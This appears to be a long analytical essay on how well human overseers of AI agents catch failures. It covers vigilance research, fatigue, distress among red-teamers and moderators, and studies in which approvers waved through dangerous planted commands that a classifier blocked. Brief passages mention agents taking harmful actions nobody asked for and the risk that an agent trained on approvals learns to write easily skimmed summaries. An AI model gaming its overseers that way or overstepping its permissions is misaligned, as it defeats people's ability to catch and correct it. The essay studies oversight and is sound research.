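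Recent work casts more doubt on the idea that attention declines because a fixed supply runs out. In the September 2026 editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek conclude that no single theory accounts for the evidence, and they highlight experiments in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline. It is hard to see how caring more about a task would restore an observer's exhausted resources. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* raises a similar difficulty about feedback. A defender of depletion could reply that feedback persuades people to use more of a supply that is still shrinking, and the paper suggests testing this with tasks that should drain the supply at different speeds.

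According to a third family of theories, attention declines because people choose, though not always consciously, to direct it elsewhere. They keep comparing the task with other things they could be doing, and a watch on which nothing happens seems less worthwhile. The human-factors researcher Peter Hancock goes further and attributes the decline to the watch being imposed by somebody else. If he is even partly right, overseers who are free to pause might pay better attention for that reason alone. Some evidence points in this direction, since people can do better when they control the pace of the task, and rest breaks restore at least some of their lost performance. This is the best support that vigilance research offers for a liberty to stop at will, but it is indirect, because controlling the pace of a task is not the same as being allowed to leave it.

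### Seeing less, or needing more convincing

An overseer who misses more problems in the afternoon may have become worse at telling good behaviour from bad, or more reluctant to flag what she sees. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts in which the refund agent misbehaved and 100 in which it did not. (Real misbehaviour would be much rarer.) The bad transcripts make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags a transcript when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. In the morning she catches 84 of the bad ones and flags 16 harmless ones by mistake. In the afternoon she catches only 69 of the bad ones. The table shows two ways this could happen.

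| | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Afternoon, with a stricter threshold | 69 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Afternoon, with poorer discrimination | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The figures come from two bell curves of the reviewer's suspicion, one for each group of transcripts. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, which psychologists write as *d′*. In the morning, the peaks are two standard deviations apart and her threshold is halfway between them. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation gives the second row. In the third row, the threshold is again halfway between the peaks, but they are only one standard deviation apart.

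Someone who counted only the bad transcripts the overseer caught could not tell the two afternoons apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise much of the research on vigilance for this problem. The two kinds of decline need different remedies. If her threshold has become stricter, she can still tell good transcripts from bad as well as she could in the morning, but she wants more evidence before she acts. Her employer might win back the lost catches by making false stops less of a burden on her, for example by no longer asking for reasons or imposing penalties. If her discrimination has worsened, the same policy would produce many false stops, because she would have to flag 50 of the 100 harmless transcripts to catch 84 bad ones again. She needs a rest, a replacement or clearer evidence. The right to leave might give her a rest or a replacement, but the right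 to halt the agent would give her none of the three.

Psychologists have changed their minds more than once about whether observers become less sensitive or raise their threshold for reporting. Reviews in the 1970s mostly blamed the threshold. In 1995, a meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of them. The average decline was about 0.7 times the random variation in the scores, which is not a small effect. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such declines are illusory. An observer who makes no false alarms at the start cannot make fewer at the end, so when her threshold rises, only her catches go down, and the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

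They tested the argument by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and caused enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the targets and lures, the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that measurement can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they think it would go too far to reject the loss altogether. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley and colleagues attributed the decline to changes in the threshold, in how often people guess and in how often they lapse, meaning that they aren't attending to the task at all. They found no change in sensitivity.

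Lapses in attention weaken the case for an unconditional right to end an interaction. A freer right might encourage an overseer to act on a suspicion she would keep to herself under a strict threshold, but during a lapse she has no suspicion to act on. Lapses may do limited damage when overseers read rather than watch a screen for movement. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* found that lapses increased over time in a monitoring task that required thought rather than sharp eyes, but their effects on people's answers were modest and partly cancelled out.

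### Why rare problems get missed

Thresholds for reporting a signal also rise in laboratories, where volunteers lose no pay for a false alarm, so fear of the consequences can't be the whole explanation. One proposal is that observers begin by expecting too many signals and adjust as they learn how few there are, which would be reasonable.

Suppose again that a missed stop does 19 times as much harm as a needless one, so the overseer should act whenever the probability of trouble exceeds 5%. If one transcript in 20 is bad, the probability is already 5% before she reads a word, and any evidence of trouble justifies a flag. If one in 1,000 is bad, the probability starts at 0.1%, and to reach 5% she needs evidence about 53 times as likely to come from a bad transcript as from a harmless one. A reviewer with the morning's sensitivity who followed this rule perfectly would catch 84% of the bad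 transcripts in the first case and only 16% in the second, even though her attention was equally good in both.

Real observers show the same tendency. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Klein and Feltmate describe an earlier experiment in which the share of displays with a target varied between 2% and 36%. People caught more targets and raised more false alarms when targets were common.

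The better an AI system behaves, the larger the share of its remaining failures a human overseer is likely to miss. Removing penalties for ending an interaction would help only if she requires more evidence before ending one than the consequences of a mistake justify. If she already requires the right amount, she will catch more failures only when the evidence becomes clearer.

### One dangerous command among many

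Anthropic tested approvers more directly in a study it published in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded how each tester responded.

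The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that it had allowed. By these figures, 110 commands got past both, and adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

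Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline explains little of their overall failure. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143, and still have approved more than 870. Most of them weren't reading closely enough even at the start, before much fatigue could have built up.

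The prompts may not have caused the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the group that saw the command after 50 prompts may have had a larger share of careless testers from the start than the group that saw it early, because people who click through prompts without reading them get through more of them.

The study also doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands. A tester who denied every command would have scored 100%. Without the rate for safe commands, we can't tell whether testers failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and approved the command anyway. They had some reason to approve it, since the code was not theirs and deleting a database in a test environment did them no harm. Approving everything to finish the job was a fairly sensible strategy for them. An engineer migrating her own company's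 customer records has far more to lose and might well do better than 13.6%.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and some of its evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to either, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

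Anthropic's earlier figures for the classifier were also less favorable. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, according to the company's engineering account of the system. In the same account, Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for a person who checks every action carefully. The August article still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the customer migration.

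The day after the August article appeared, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would clearly not produce safe behaviour. He was more cautious about the classifier, because it still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks hidden in web pages and files.

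### Approval as a habit

Usage figures also suggest that people examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. The comparison is not a clean test of attention, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and users may reject a plan only to change a detail. Still, the rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to tell the agent no. Unlike the fortieth shell command of an afternoon, a plan arrives once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

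Many users eventually stop answering prompts at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even a careful reading of the prompt would not reveal the danger.

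Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference too small to mean much. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action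 in the survey.

The survey's data are self-reported and cannot show what causes what. People who know about the risks may also be more honest about their habits. Still, the survey does not support the hope that overseers who understand the danger will look for it. However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files without scrutiny.

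### Looking carefully and still missing the problem

Overseers of agents can miss things even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people as they oversaw an agent's work. They kept running tests and inspecting outputs, yet none of this gave them the specific evidence they needed to spot a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Sometimes they had useful evidence and misread it. Their success at finding defects varied a good deal from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

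Better displays have not solved this so far. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Overseers who become more confident without becoming more accurate have less reason to stop the agent when they should.

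In signal detection terms, these people resemble the reviewer with poor discrimination, except that they discriminate poorly from the start of the day. Rest would not help them because they don't know which test to run.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". In industrial plants and aircraft, she wrote, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for problems the automation can't handle. She cited Mackworth's work, which had shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. The operator also loses practice, and so is unprepared to take over.

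Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. An agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Its user answers one routine prompt after another, which encourages quick, automatic thinking that is hard to switch off when an unusual case arrives. She also writes less of the code and grows more distant from it, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

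Developers often train agents using people's approvals as a sign that the agent did well. A tired overseer may approve anything that sounds fluent and confident, and an agent trained on her approvals could learn to write summaries that are easy to skim. The next overseer would then find it harder to notice a problem. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

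Mitchell and her co-authors don't expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action partway through a long plan. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. They doubt that clearer explanations would be enough, because a person reads an explanation with the same weakened attention and may trust the agent more merely because it offered one. The results for the interface that made people faster and more confident, but no more accurate, support this.

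The argument that oversight reduces attention is stronger than the argument that it erodes skill. The evidence cited for lasting harm includes self-reports from developers and early brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model's help. Neither shows that an experienced approver catches fewer dangerous commands after a year of supervising agents than she did at the start. Older research on automation makes it reasonable to guess that she would lose some skill, but nobody can yet say how much.

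### What a right to stop could do for a fading overseer

Research on vigilance suggests that declining judgement is a weaker reason than it seems to stop overseers from halting agents late in a shift. As a watch goes on, people tend to report fewer real signals and also fewer false ones. A tiring overseer therefore mostly misses things she should have stopped, and does not start halting agents at random. If her threshold for halting has risen, the few halts she does make deserve more trust than before. In the example of the 200 transcripts, 84% of the reviewer's flags were correct in the morning, and 91% were correct in the afternoon with the stricter threshold. Her flags would become less reliable only if she got worse at telling real problems from false ones. An employer who put extra conditions on late halts would usually be guarding against mistaken halts, which are rarer than missed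 ones.

But the same finding shows a limit to what the right can achieve. The testers in Anthropic's study could deny any command with a click, without giving a reason or waiting for anyone's agreement. Some may have worried that a denial would slow them down or look bad, but in most respects they had an unconditional right to refuse. Still, 910 of the 1,053 approved the dangerous command, and the right couldn't help those who didn't notice the command.

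The right to leave looks more promising, since it might let an overseer go before she misses something. Hemmerich and her co-authors note that the familiar curve of declining attention describes groups, and that few individuals follow it closely. Any fixed limit would therefore be too long for some people and needlessly short for others, which is an argument for letting each overseer choose when to leave. But she would have to know when her attention was failing. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them. An overseer like that would see no reason to leave, so scheduled breaks may protect her better than the right to leave.

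## Fatigue and distress among overseers

Fatigue builds up more slowly than the vigilance decrement, over long hours awake, short nights and prolonged mental effort, and it can impair arithmetic or memory as well as the detection of rare signals. The decrement sets in early in a watch, and a break can undo much of it. A fatigued reviewer will probably get worse towards the end of a long shift, and worse still towards the end of a week of bad nights, and a break will help only partly because she needs sleep.

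Losing a single night of sleep has a real but fairly small effect on short tests. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to stay awake all night or sleep normally, then tested them three times the next day. In the morning, the typical sleepless participant took 503 milliseconds to react to a letter on the screen, compared with 474 for the typical rested participant, and solved 8.0 two-digit additions a minute, compared with 8.8. The typical score on a spatial memory test was the same in both groups.

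Many overseers will start a shift after several short nights in a row, though few will have stayed up all night. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* cites research in which attention kept worsening as sleep loss accumulated.

### Knowing when to leave

An overseer with an unconditional right to end an interaction must still notice when she should use it. Sundelin and colleagues asked participants to rate their own performance after each test, from 1 (very poor) to 9 (very good). In the sleep-deprived group, 51% of ratings were at or above the median for all participants, compared with 68% in the rested group. As a group, the sleep-deprived participants seemed to realise that they were doing worse.

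Individual participants were poor judges of their own performance. Those who had lost a night's sleep correctly rated themselves above or below the median 55% of the time, compared with 59% for rested participants. Guessing would be right about half the time. Losing sleep barely worsened their judgement, but only because it was already so poor.

Experienced overseers may judge their own impairment better than this study suggests. It tested whether people knew how their performance compared with other people's, but a reviewer needs to know how hers compares with her own on a good day. The tests were also new to most participants. Sundelin and colleagues point out that drivers who feel sleepy and impaired do drive worse, and a reviewer who has read thousands of transcripts may be similarly able to tell when her work is suffering. People can also overestimate their impairment. In another study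 that Sundelin and colleagues cite, nurses on night shifts thought they had done badly on a reaction test when their reactions were not much impaired. An overseer who made the same mistake might use an unconditional right to leave when she was still fit to work.

Repeated short nights are more worrying because people seem to get used to feeling tired. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale, averaging 3.2 before a week of restricted sleep, 3.8 after one short night, 4.7 after four, and 4.7 after seven. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes a similar pattern in older work, where sleepiness rose clearly after the first five-hour night but only modestly over the next six days. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*,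 people who had lost a moderate amount of sleep noticed their own decline, but the paper cites evidence that this awareness fades when the short nights continue.

A reviewer at the end of a bad week may therefore feel no worse than she did on Thursday and see no new reason to leave, even though she is missing more. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to train overseers to recognise the signs of fatigue. This training should probably teach them to count their hours of sleep as well as ask themselves how they feel. Employers can also limit shifts, which doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement.

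### The parole judges and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring, so that after many of them people decide less carefully or fall back on an easy default. An approver who has answered 60 permission prompts would seem likely to experience it. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of judges' rulings there (1,112 of them, according to *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts*). The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The usual interpretation is that tired judges chose the option that took the least thought and carried the least risk, which was to leave the prisoner where he was.

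A drop from 65% to nearly zero is very large, and critics soon offered more mundane explanations. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* mentions one, which is that the drop came from the order of the cases rather than from lunch. Prisoners without lawyers, who lost more often anyway, tended to come up last in a session. Another explanation is that favourable rulings took longer. A judge who can guess which cases will be long may put them off until after the break, so the last few cases before it will be mostly refusals even if the judge isn't tired.

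Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that the critics' main conclusion was that the original study had overestimated the effect. They add that an unpublished replication attempt found a weaker effect, and that later studies of courts have produced conflicting results.

They also identify a deeper problem, which is that this kind of research rarely includes a prediction of what tired people will do. Researchers have used decision fatigue to explain both why doctors prescribe antibiotics more readily late in the day and why they become more cautious about recommending surgery. If nearly any change over a day counts as evidence, the theory is of little use for predicting how a tired overseer will behave. She might approve everything in the queue, or she might halt the agent to be safe.

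To get round this, Andersson and colleagues committed to specific predictions and had a journal accept their plan before they ran the main analysis. They studied specialist nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who listen to callers and rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. Callers reach whichever nurse is free, so nurses can't save easy cases for later in the day. For some hours of the day, nurses nearing the end of a morning shift work alongside colleagues who have just started. The researchers compared these two groups, as well as calls before and after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they personally used most, and would rate cases as more urgent, since sending a patient on for care is a safe choice that avoids further questions.

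Neither prediction came true. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. A pilot with 203,100 judgements by 200 nurses had also suggested no effect.

This is better evidence than the parole study, and it makes a large, general decision fatigue effect hard to believe. But it doesn't show that tired nurses judge as well as fresh ones, because the study measured only which ratings they gave. A tired nurse could give the usual mix of ratings while assigning more of them to the wrong patients. Nurses also talk with their callers, which probably helps them stay alert more than reading an eightieth transcript would. Still, employers and campaigners can't rely on the parole study to claim that overseers' decisions deteriorate after a certain number of hours.

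### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers do tire with each decision, sending them more decisions could make an AI agent less safe. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An agent proposes actions, and an automated guard gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. With a lower threshold, the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through, but the reviewer has more to read.

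The reviewer in the simulation is a formula. Her reliability, the chance that she catches a dangerous action put in front of her, depends only on how many reviews she has done. For the review numbered *ℓ*, it is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is her capacity. Suppose *C* is 25. She is perfect for the first 25 reviews, and then loses two percentage points with each further one. At the 50th review her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. It reaches the floor of 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

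Turan tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan had labelled 83 of them as actions that should be blocked or need approval. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through because the guard allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when she reviews everything |
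|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the overseer has a capacity of 25, sending her all 125 actions lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, while sending her 80 (64%) lets through about 35. Her reliability averages only 48% when she reviews all 125, because she does nearly half of the reviews at her lowest reliability. It averages almost 65% when she reviews 80. The guard then lets some dangerous actions past without her seeing them, but she catches enough additional ones among the rest to outweigh those misses.

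However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says so plainly. A reviewer who gets worse with every decision past a limit is bound to do worse reviewing everything than sharing the work with a guard that doesn't miss too much. The simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, but the evidence from Swedish nurses gives some reason to doubt that they do. Turan also simulated the human disagreement, by having an AI model play three characters to find out how far reviewers differ about what is risky. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

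The model strongly supports letting reviewers leave, but this depends on a fresh reviewer being perfect, which Turan calls optimistic. Under that assumption, if a fresh reviewer took over after every 25 reviews, five people could check all 125 actions and let nothing dangerous through. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, however, people blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If a fresh reviewer catches 17%, replacing reviewers every 25 reviews would only keep the rate at 17%.

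Other researchers have come a little closer to a curve based on real people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a more realistic shape, in which the reviewer warms up, peaks and then declines, but its curves are also simulated. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) takes its curves from people who sorted small photographs into ten categories. Nine of these annotators passed the attention checks but became more than ten percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of their sessions. However, about 2,500 people worked on that collection of images, and in a group that large a few will do much worse in the second half by chance. The nine show that such declines occur, but we can't infer from them how a typical reviewer performs, let alone one who is reading an agent's commands. Turan proposes a study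 that would fit the curve to people reviewing agents' actions, and knows of no earlier one.

### What the work does to the people who do it

Tired overseers may fail to prevent harm to others. The work can also harm the overseers themselves, which gives them a separate reason to want to be able to end an interaction.

Researchers have studied red-teamers less than content moderators, who decide what social media sites and search engines should remove. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers' wellbeing. Their work resembles moderation but could be more distressing, because they have to think of something vile, ask for it and keep pushing until they get it, whereas moderators look at what somebody else has made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers to actors who play disturbing parts.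 Knowing that the other party is only software may not protect them. The paper describes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and some stress remained even when she communicated only by text.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans look down on, to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to express that prejudice. Participants' distress rose sharply, with an average increase 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. They also came to believe that others saw their group less favorably,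 though their own self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study had no comparison group, and it doesn't show how long the distress lasted because the second measurement came right after the task. It may also understate the risk, because the researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 professional moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, but some people described guilt, constant wariness, or being unable to watch violent films. Red-teamers who were better at the job could feel worse about what they had made the model produce. Workers who spent more hours a week on harmful material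 slept worse, and poor sleep was linked somewhat more strongly to the length of unbroken stretches. If the material causes the bad sleep, distress also adds to fatigue, but people who sleep badly may simply find the same hours harder.

Studies of moderators are larger, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers measured mental illness. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. About 26% scored high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% to suggest depression. The researchers then studied 19 moderators in the United States and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. The questionnaire suggested that five of the 19 moderators had PTSD, but trained interviewers found it in only one. The questionnaire percentages therefore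 probably overstate how many moderators have PTSD. In the interviews, however, moderators still had more severe symptoms than the comparison group and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, so the problem is not an artefact of the questionnaires.

Among the 166 moderators, hours a day spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their symptoms were, which seems to count against the view that leaving early protects people. Negative habits of thought and general stress predicted severity much better, and moderators who rated their workplace culture poorly were more depressed. But the analysis adjusted for how much people's intrusive memories upset them. If exposure does harm through such memories, that adjustment would hide much of its effect. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in which more exposure went with more distress. It seems reasonable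 to conclude that time away from the material helps some people but won't make up for a bad employer.

### What employers offer

Some employers already let people avoid distressing material. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic described their precautions in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Their red-teamers had no required topics and could avoid anything they found unpleasant. Reviewers of the resulting conversations saw a preview of each one and could skip it. The company paid them by the hour because quotas add to the stress. In 49 mood reports from 15 reviewers, the average score for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. However, the reviewers were a select group who already had a closer relationship with the researchers, and any who hated the work may not have replied.

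Other companies offer help after the event. Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One worker found the sessions useless because she was not allowed to discuss problems outside work. Several felt under pressure to keep going because their employers judged them by hours worked or items reviewed, so stopping could count against them even if excellent therapy was available.

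### The case for leaving without explanation

These findings support a right to withdraw without giving a reason, getting permission, being penalized or being overruled. A red-teamer who must give a reason has to describe his distress to someone who controls his future work, and Pendse and colleagues note that stigma already makes people reluctant to talk about it. Many red-teamers are also contractors bound by confidentiality agreements, who risk their income if they complain. A red-teamer who needed permission would have to keep working while someone else decided, and a penalty would push him to stay when he shouldn't. A manager with the power to overrule him could order him to continue, which would prolong his distress.

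People's poor judgment of their own performance also matters less for distress than for fatigue. A tired reviewer may feel fine while missing half of what she should catch. With distress, the feeling is a large part of the harm, and the overseer can hardly be wrong about having it. She may still fail to foresee later harm, since some people feel all right at the time and have trouble sleeping a month later. The right to leave doesn't help them, so employers would still need to monitor how much harmful material each person sees.

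An employer might worry that people who can leave freely will do so all the time. Kim and colleagues let their 20 participants stop at any moment, for any reason, and keep their full pay. One stopped, ten minutes early, and 14 said they would have liked longer. But a single 45-minute session is much easier to sit through than a year of eight-hour shifts, and the participants had volunteered to expose a prejudice that affected them personally. A bored employee would be more tempted to leave, unless leaving one task meant moving to another.

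A more serious objection is that leaving passes the upsetting material to someone else. If the reviewer skips a transcript about child abuse, a colleague has to read it or nobody does. The right to leave can still reduce the total harm, because people differ in what upsets them and the colleague may cope better. If the team is too small, though, its most conscientious member will end up with the worst transcripts.

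This argument does not justify giving an overseer power over the AI system. Once the reviewer has closed the transcript and gone home, halting the refund agent would not help her further. The red-teamer's wellbeing is a good reason for him to end his own session, but not for him to shut down a colleague's.

The approver's right to leave is harder to separate from a right to pause the work, because the migration waits at the next prompt until someone replaces her. She should still be able to go home if she is ill or distraught, and the company can avoid the delay by having a second approver on call. If it doesn't, the delay results from its staffing, and it would be unfair to charge her for the lost hours.

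### Stops by tired and upset overseers

A tired or distressed overseer might also end interactions that should continue. Research on vigilance suggests that people raise fewer false alarms the longer they keep watch, but fatigue and distress may not have the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that fatigue leads to more false stops. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, volunteers became more impulsive after short nights. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists wrongly flagged about 17% of cancer-free scans in the early morning and about 28% by late morning. Something other than tiredness may explain that difference, and Hemmerich and colleagues described mammogram readers whose detection of cancer did not get worse over time. The two findings are compatible, since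 a reader can keep detecting cancers while wrongly flagging more healthy patients.

Yet impulsive people do whatever is easiest, and for an approver who has clicked "allow" 40 times, the easiest thing is to click it again, so her impulsiveness would lead to missed stops. The Swedish nurses did not rate cases as more urgent when they had been working longer, and a more urgent rating was their closest equivalent to a false stop. Distress might also lead to either missed or false stops. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that being hardened to harmful material could cloud a person's judgement, which would lead to missed stops, and another felt both hardened and oversensitive.

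Whether the extra false stops would matter depends on how often the AI system misbehaves. Suppose a reviewer's false alarms rose as much as the radiologists' did, from about 17% of harmless transcripts to 28%, and a missed stop is 19 times as harmful as a false one. If one transcript in 20 is bad, she would wrongly flag about 105 more in every 1,000. Those would do as much harm as five or six missed stops, so they would be worth accepting if she also caught six more of the 50 bad transcripts. If only one transcript in 1,000 is bad, she would wrongly flag about 110 more, which would do more harm than catching the one bad transcript could prevent.

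When an agent is well behaved, an overseer who halts it too readily can do more damage than one who misses its rare failures through inattention. This gives employers a reason to allow overseers more freedom to withdraw than to halt the agent. If an upset reviewer leaves, a colleague can read the next transcript with a clear head and halt the agent if necessary. If she instead halts it because she can't bear to read any more, its customers have to wait, and she gets no more relief than she would have by going home.

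## Why people carry on when they are free to stop

An overseer can be rested, alert and worried about what an agent is doing, and still let it continue. The case for an unconditional right assumes that this happens often (its second premise) and that having to justify a stop is one of the reasons (its third). If the approver hesitates to halt the migration because she would have to explain herself to her manager, the company can stop asking for explanations. But that probably won't make her less hesitant if the reason is that she has spent a whole day on the job and it is nearly finished.

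### Money and effort already spent

Psychologists have studied the sunk-commitment effect for decades, usually with money and as "sunk cost". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival launched a faster and far more economical version. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the budget anyway. Another group had to decide whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane after the rival's launch, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

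The money already spent is gone whatever the company does next, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Arkes and Blumer suggest that people count it because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted it. Investing may also make people too hopeful. In a repeat of the experiment, students whose company had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, while the others put it at 34. An overseer with a day's work behind her might overrate the chance that an agent will finish safely, without feeling that she was taking a risk.

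But the first group also had a good reason to continue. One more million would get them a $10 million plane, whereas the second group's million would buy only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. But that version required ten times as much new money, so it doesn't settle the matter. The red-teamer is in a similar position at turn 60. Another 40 turns will give the evaluation team a complete 100-turn test, and starting again would take 100. Some overseers who seem to persist irrationally have probably judged correctly that the end is close and worth reaching.

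Arkes and Blumer's field study avoids this problem. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They all got the same tickets. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets each, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. Over the last five, the groups no longer differed reliably. The study was small (54 people, after the researchers dropped six who were buying as couples), and the early difference was statistically significant only by a fairly lenient test. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost matters.

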